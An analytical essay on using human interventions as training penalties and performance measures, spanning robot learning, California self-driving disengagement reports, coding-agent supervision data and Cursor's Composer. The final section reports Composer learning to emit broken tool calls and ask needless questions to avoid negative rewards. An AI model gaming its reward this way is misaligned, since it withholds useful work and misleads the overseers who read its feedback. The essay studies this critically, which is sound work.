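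Li and colleagues' method, HACO, learned from human drivers in a simulator, where a late takeover cannot hurt anyone. They scaled the penalty by how much the agent's action differed from the human's because people react late, and the live supervision in Zhu and colleagues' experiments supports that concern. But this penalty treats the human's action as the standard, so Luo and colleagues list HACO among the methods that assume an optimal expert. If a driver swerves when braking would have been better, HACO's penalty is misleading, while RLIF records only that a takeover happened.

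### Do interventions fall without a penalty?

The main alternative to penalising takeovers is to learn from the supervisor's corrections. HG-DAgger, which only copies them, needs no reward function and can work well if the human is skilled. In Luo and colleagues' pen-turning simulation, HG-DAgger scored 73 with a supervisor at about 90 per cent of expert level, but 29 with one at about 10 per cent. RLIF scored 88 and 64 with the same supervisors.

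HIL-SERL combines human corrections with a task reward. The operators first record examples of success and failure and train a classifier to recognise success. The classifier supplies the reward. The operators then add a few demonstrations and supervise the robot as it practises. The program stores each correction with both the demonstrations and the ordinary experience, and training draws on both stores, so corrections come up often. The system does not penalise takeovers. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced the system, reports near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

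Zhang and colleagues found that the intervention ratio, the share of steps under the supervisor's control, fell during training for every method they tested in simulation, including HIL-SERL. This is to be expected, because the task reward already favours a robot that succeeds quickly and without mistakes, and such a robot needs less help.

Part of the decline also comes from operators deliberately intervening less. The HIL-SERL team writes that its operators intervene often at the start and "gradually reduce the amount of interventions" as the robot gets better. In Zhang and colleagues' box task, HIL-SERL's ratio fell even though its success rate remained far below that of GAINS. For HIL-SERL on that task, the falling ratio was at best a weak sign of better performance, although Zhang and colleagues read it as such a sign.

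When the supervisor is automatic, changes in human judgement cannot explain a fall in interventions. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced HIL-SERL's operator with a program that follows fixed rules. For example, when the robot strays more than 2 centimetres from a demonstrated path, the program guides it back to within 5 millimetres. The robot receives a reward for success and no penalty for being guided. The number of guided steps still fell during training on six physical tasks, and on five of them the robot reached 100 per cent success at least as quickly as with HIL-SERL. The fall is exaggerated towards the end of training because the program permanently stops intervening after the first successful attempt with fewer than ten interventions.

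A fall in interventions is therefore poor evidence that a penalty worked. Testing the penalty requires measuring how much further or faster interventions fall with it than without it, and on physical robots only the peg-insertion ablation does this directly.

With no penalty, HIL-SERL reached 90 per cent success on the same easy task after 10 minutes and 100 per cent within the 20-minute budget, so a robot can learn this task quickly without one. Iavorskaia and colleagues' method without its penalty had reached only 92 per cent after 30 minutes. The ablation shows that their method depends heavily on its penalty, perhaps because the designers had tuned the rest of the method with the penalty in place. On the harder peg task, their complete method ended at 96 per cent and HIL-SERL at 94, and the main difference was again how quickly they reached those rates.

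HIL-SERL did much worse on the longer tasks. It never learned to route a cable round an obstacle and plug it in, while the complete method succeeded in 88 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the number of cameras. But the complete method started from a policy that already succeeded in 46 to 70 per cent of attempts, and no experiment separates the effect of this starting policy from the effect of the penalty.

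In a task where the robot had to insert a lid one edge first, HIL-SERL learned to push the lid straight through in 16 per cent of tests, which risks damaging the parts. The other method's base policy had already learned the correct order from demonstrations, so the comparison is not evidence that a penalty would have discouraged this behaviour.

The amount of human intervention HIL-SERL needs also varies widely between laboratories. *UniIntervene++* reports an average human intervention rate for HIL-SERL, presumably the share of steps under human control, of 54 per cent over five physical tasks, ranging from 39 per cent for moving a ring to 77 per cent for folding a towel. The average success rate was 84 per cent. These figures leave plenty of room for a method that needs less supervision, with or without a penalty.

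Some recent methods reduce the burden by copying corrections more selectively. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* has the robot imitate corrections closely where they seem reliable and rely more on the task reward elsewhere. The method learned at least 50 per cent faster than HIL-SERL on nine physical tasks. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares it with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five more, and tests the final policies without human intervention, which makes it easier to tell how well the robot performs on its own.

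*UniIntervene++* penalises the program that calls for help but leaves the robot's own reward unchanged, so the robot's policy has no direct incentive to avoid being helped. The program decides whether the robot should continue alone, move back towards a demonstrated path or hand over to a scripted routine. It receives a penalty for each call and for long calls, so it learns not to call for help needlessly. Human interventions fell to 0.77 per cent and average success rose to 90 per cent.

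The 0.77 per cent figure excludes automated help, so it does not measure how well the robot performs by itself. To measure that, the system regularly blocks automated help for a short stretch and records how far the robot gets along the demonstrated path. The system lengthens the next stretch after several good ones in a row, and shortens it if the robot strays too far or a human has to step in for safety.

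## Intervention counts in deployed vehicles and software agents

Until 2026, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report each year how often their cars *disengaged*, which usually meant that a test driver took back control. A company that trained its cars with an intervention penalty would base it on the same takeovers, so whatever distorts the reports would also distort the penalty.

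### What counted as a disengagement

The rule behind the reports, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered cases where a car with a test driver left autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the driver to take manual control immediately.

The second kind depends on judgement, because no instrument in the car records whether safety required a takeover. The driver had a moment to decide whether to take the wheel, and the company, which kept the data and wrote the report, later decided whether the event met the definition. If a driver took over behind a wobbling cyclist when the car was already slowing down, one company might report a disengagement, while another might class the takeover as a precaution not strictly required for safety.

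Even the regulator, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), described the rule more broadly than its text. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says that companies had to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. One company could have followed the text and another the DMV's description, both in good faith, and their published figures would not have been comparable.

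### Two fleets with the same faults

Company policy can change the number of interventions even when the definition of an intervention is clear. Suppose two fleets of identical cars each drive 100,000 miles and begin to make a mistake 200 times. In one fleet, drivers take over at the first sign of trouble. In the other, they wait until a collision looks likely, because their company wants to see whether the car recovers.

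| What the fault would have led to | Faults in each fleet | Takeovers, cautious fleet | Takeovers, patient fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collision | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| A near miss | 60 | 54 | 12 |
| Nothing, because the car would have recovered | 120 | 96 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 170 | 30 |

The patient fleet's cars are no better than the cautious fleet's, but it reports one takeover every 3,333 miles, compared with one every 588 miles for the cautious fleet. This makes the patient fleet look almost six times as good, even though it has had two collisions that the cautious fleet avoided.

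If both companies trained on these takeovers, the cautious fleet's cars would receive 170 penalties, more than half of them for situations the car would have recovered from. Only 12 per cent would be for faults that were leading to a collision, compared with 60 per cent in the patient fleet. The patient drivers' takeovers are therefore better evidence of dangerous mistakes. But the company gets that evidence by accepting collisions, and each penalty comes more moves after the original mistake. A model like LaND's, which learns from logs where people take over, would have the same problem.

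The choice of roads also affects the rate. If a car makes 4 mistakes per 1,000 miles in the city and 0.5 on motorways, a company that does 80 per cent of its test miles in the city will record 3.3 mistakes per 1,000 miles. Reducing the city share to 20 per cent would lower the rate to 1.2, a drop of almost two-thirds with the same cars.

Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, took the reports as proof that the cars were not safe enough to run without a human driver, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. The California DMV eventually decided that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and dropped them. Commenters on the draft rules had asked for a narrower measure that would spare companies from reporting routine deactivations. Any commenters with test fleets had an interest in reporting less, but their request was reasonable, as the cautious fleet's 96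 needless takeovers show. A takeover shows that somebody thought the car needed help, which is weaker evidence that the car was unsafe than Consumer Watchdog took it to be.

### The rule that replaced it

The California DMV announced new rules on 28 April 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The part on testing, *Order to Adopt*, counts a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a system failure. It defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the car from reliably doing its share of the driving, including cases where its performance is only degraded. Companies report monthly, giving the time, place and cause of each event.

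Companies must include these failures regardless of what their simulations predict would have happened. After a takeover, a company can replay the scene in a simulator with the car left in control, and if the simulated car recovers, the company could argue that the takeover was unnecessary. Such replays would be a good way to identify the cautious fleet's 96 needless takeovers, but their results depend on how realistically the company's own simulator models the car and the people around it. The new rule does not allow this correction, so that companies cannot use it to shrink the count.

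The narrower definition should remove some differences between companies, but not all. If every component worked but the car changed lanes at a bad moment, the company still has to decide whether that was a malfunction. The California DMV also says that a failure counts only when the test driver takes over, so faults that patient drivers let pass would still go uncounted.

The rule also does not fully solve the problem of route choice. Companies must give the coordinates of each failure, but they report mileage as a total for each vehicle and permit type. A reader can see, for example, that eight failures happened in central San Francisco, but not whether the cars drove 1,000 miles there or 50,000.

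The new rules also require companies to report events that do not depend directly on a supervisor's judgement. These are collisions, and hard braking by the automated system on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second and decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. A fleet with few takeovers but many collisions or hard stops would deserve suspicion. However, a driver who takes over early may prevent a hard stop that the system would otherwise have made, so the caution that raises the takeover count can also lower the braking count.

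The rules took effect on 28 April 2026, according to *USA*, a notice from the testing and certification company TÜV Rheinland. The duty to report system failures began 120 days later, on 26 August. Reports for September, the first full month, are due in mid-October, so it is too early to tell whether the new count is more informative than the old one.

The count also affects whether some companies can sell their cars. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for commercial deployment, a company seeking a permit for a Level 3 car must submit its failure reports from the previous 12 months. A Level 3 car drives itself but needs a person in the driver's seat who is ready to take over. The company can improve its record by fixing the car, but also by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, much as an agent can reduce its penalty without making fewer mistakes. The rule makes it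 harder for companies to favour easy roads, because they must test throughout the conditions in which they intend the car to operate.

Small failure counts make the record harder to interpret. Most applicants must complete at least 50,000 test miles. If a car's true rate is one reportable failure per 10,000 miles, the company should expect five failures over that distance, but by chance it would report from two to nine about 93 per cent of the time. A company with three failures therefore may not have a better car than one with seven.

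Reports like these can show that something changed, but not why, because they have no control group. If a company's takeover rate halves in two years, its software may have improved, or its routes or instructions to drivers may have changed. To separate these explanations, the company could run the old and new software on the same roads, with drivers who do not know which version is in control.

### How people supervise coding agents

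Programmers who use coding agents can approve each action before the agent carries it out, or let it work and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured both habits among users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The users compared had all signed up after 19 September 2025.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with 750 sessions. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops. More experienced users interrupted around 9 per cent. Experienced users therefore approve fewer actions individually but interrupt turns almost twice as often.

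Anthropic explains both trends as a change of method. A new user checks each action first and therefore has little reason to interrupt later, while an experienced user watches and steps in when needed. This can explain the whole rise only if the two methods lead to very different interruption rates. Suppose users interrupt $a$ per cent of turns when they approve every action and $b$ per cent when they do not, and that these rates do not change with experience. If turns divide between the two methods in the same proportions as sessions, then

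$$0.8a + 0.2b = 5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6a + 0.4b = 9$$

which gives $a = 1$ and $b = 21$. Users would have to interrupt 21 times as often when they let the agent run freely. That is possible, but it seems likelier that something else contributes as well.

One possible explanation is task difficulty, since Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Another is that these users may have supervised the agent differently from their first week. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in mid-February had averaged about five sessions a day, and people who use a coding agent that heavily may differ from other users from the start. Showing that experience itself changes behaviour would require following the same people over time, preferably on similar tasks.

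### What an interruption means

An intervention penalty would treat every interruption as evidence against the agent. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason, and the most common reasons give little support to that assumption:

| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
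| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The last three reasons, about 19 per cent of the total, do not indicate a mistake by the agent. A user who has received enough help to continue alone may be interrupting because the agent did well. The largest category combines real corrections with cases where the user left something out of the request. Penalising all these interruptions equally in training would, among other things, give the agent a reason to delay being useful. The categories are uncertain because Claude sorted the interruptions and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations.

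Refusals to approve an action might be a clearer signal, because each concerns one identifiable action. But the users who decide whether to approve each action are disproportionately new, so an agent trained on their refusals would learn mainly from the people with the least experience supervising it.

Supervision also varies with the complexity of the task. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected a human who was not there. If a penalty applies only when someone objects, a lack of objections is least informative on the most complex tasks, where people are less often involved.

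### Can the count show whether users are still paying attention?

Anthropic concludes from the higher interruption rate that experienced users are not necessarily giving up oversight. The rate shows that they are still watching to some extent, but it does not measure how much they miss. As with the robot operator earlier, an interruption requires both a mistake and someone who notices it. Suppose a new user gives the agent easy work, the agent makes a serious mistake in 10 per cent of turns, and the user catches half of them. An experienced user gives it harder work, where it makes serious mistakes in 30 per cent of turns, and catches only 30 per cent of them. The experienced user then interrupts more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent, but also misses mistakes in 21 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent.

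| | New user | Experienced user |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with a serious mistake | 10% | 30% |
| Share of mistakes the user catches | 50% | 30% |
| Turns interrupted | 5% | 9% |
| Turns with a mistake that nobody catches | 5% | 21% |

The third row matches the rates Anthropic measured, but the experienced user in this example is less attentive and lets through four times as many mistakes. Other assumptions would give the same two rates with an experienced user who has become more attentive, so one cannot tell these cases apart from the interruption rate.

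The opposite case is more worrying for a training program. If a user comes to trust the agent and catches fewer of its mistakes, interruptions fall and the smaller intervention penalty looks like progress, as with the tired operators described earlier. Detecting the problem would require a separate measure of the agent's mistakes.

One way to estimate how often an agent makes serious mistakes is to plant known mistakes in its work and count how many the user catches. If users catch 30 out of 100 planted mistakes and interrupt 9 per cent of turns because of real ones, the agent is probably making serious mistakes in about 30 per cent of turns. The estimate is reliable only if the planted mistakes are about as noticeable as the real ones. The test also has to run where an uncaught mistake does no harm, such as in a copy of the project.

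Anthropic measured both human interventions and task success in its employees' use of Claude Code. From August to December, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and the agent's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. This is better evidence of improvement than the falling count alone, because less attention from employees would not in itself make the agent succeed more often. But Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, and if it overlooked the same mistakes as the employees, it would also have reported an improvement. The figures also cannot show what caused any improvement, because the software, the models and the employees' choice of tasks could all have changed over those five months.

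### A coding model trained on its users' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the company, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from conversations with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The rewards cover more than interventions, but they include penalties when users react negatively, and the model twice learned to avoid these penalties without doing better work.

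The first case involved *tool calls*, the instructions a model issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to issue broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them. Discarded examples gave no positive reward either, but broken calls probably became more common because each negative reward for a failed attempt made such attempts less likely. That raised the probability of other responses, and broken calls were among the few responses to a hard task that training never discouraged. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

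Wang and colleagues' drone experiments had a similar gap in principle, because the researchers discarded episodes with crashes, so a crash carried no penalty. A designer can create such an exemption without noticing by discarding bad data.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user accepts it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance then earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the question scores better. A heavier penalty would produce even fewer edits. If a rejected edit earned −3, the question would score better whenever the chance of acceptance was below 75 per cent.

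Jackson and colleagues write that the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if they had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function. The rejection rate alone might have looked good, because a model that edits only when it is almost certain to be right will have few edits rejected.

This makes an agent's requests for help harder to interpret. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and took this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also warned that the questions might be unnecessary or badly timed. Composer's questions probably also clustered around difficult work, but for a less welcome reason. To tell the two apart, a developer could check whether users' answers change what the agent does next. If they don't, the questions were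 probably unnecessary.

Cursor's account is good evidence that a deployed model can learn to avoid negative feedback, since the developers found the behaviour in their own product and could trace it to particular rules in their training program. It is poor evidence of how common such behaviour is, because Jackson and colleagues chose two examples to illustrate the problem and could choose only from those they had noticed.

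They also report an A/B test comparing users given the new version with users given the old one. The new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and responses arrived 10.3 per cent faster. This is stronger evidence than a trend over time, because a general change in users' moods or habits would affect both groups. But the new version's mistakes may have been harder to notice, which would also produce fewer complaints and longer-lasting edits. The test also compares two versions of a model, so it does not isolate the effect of the negative rewards.

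Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and will object if the model does not help. This holds for broken tool calls and endless questions, which users can see, but less so for code that runs correctly and contains a security flaw nobody finds for months. Composer currently receives most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so training would have rewarded the edit long before anyone found the flaw.
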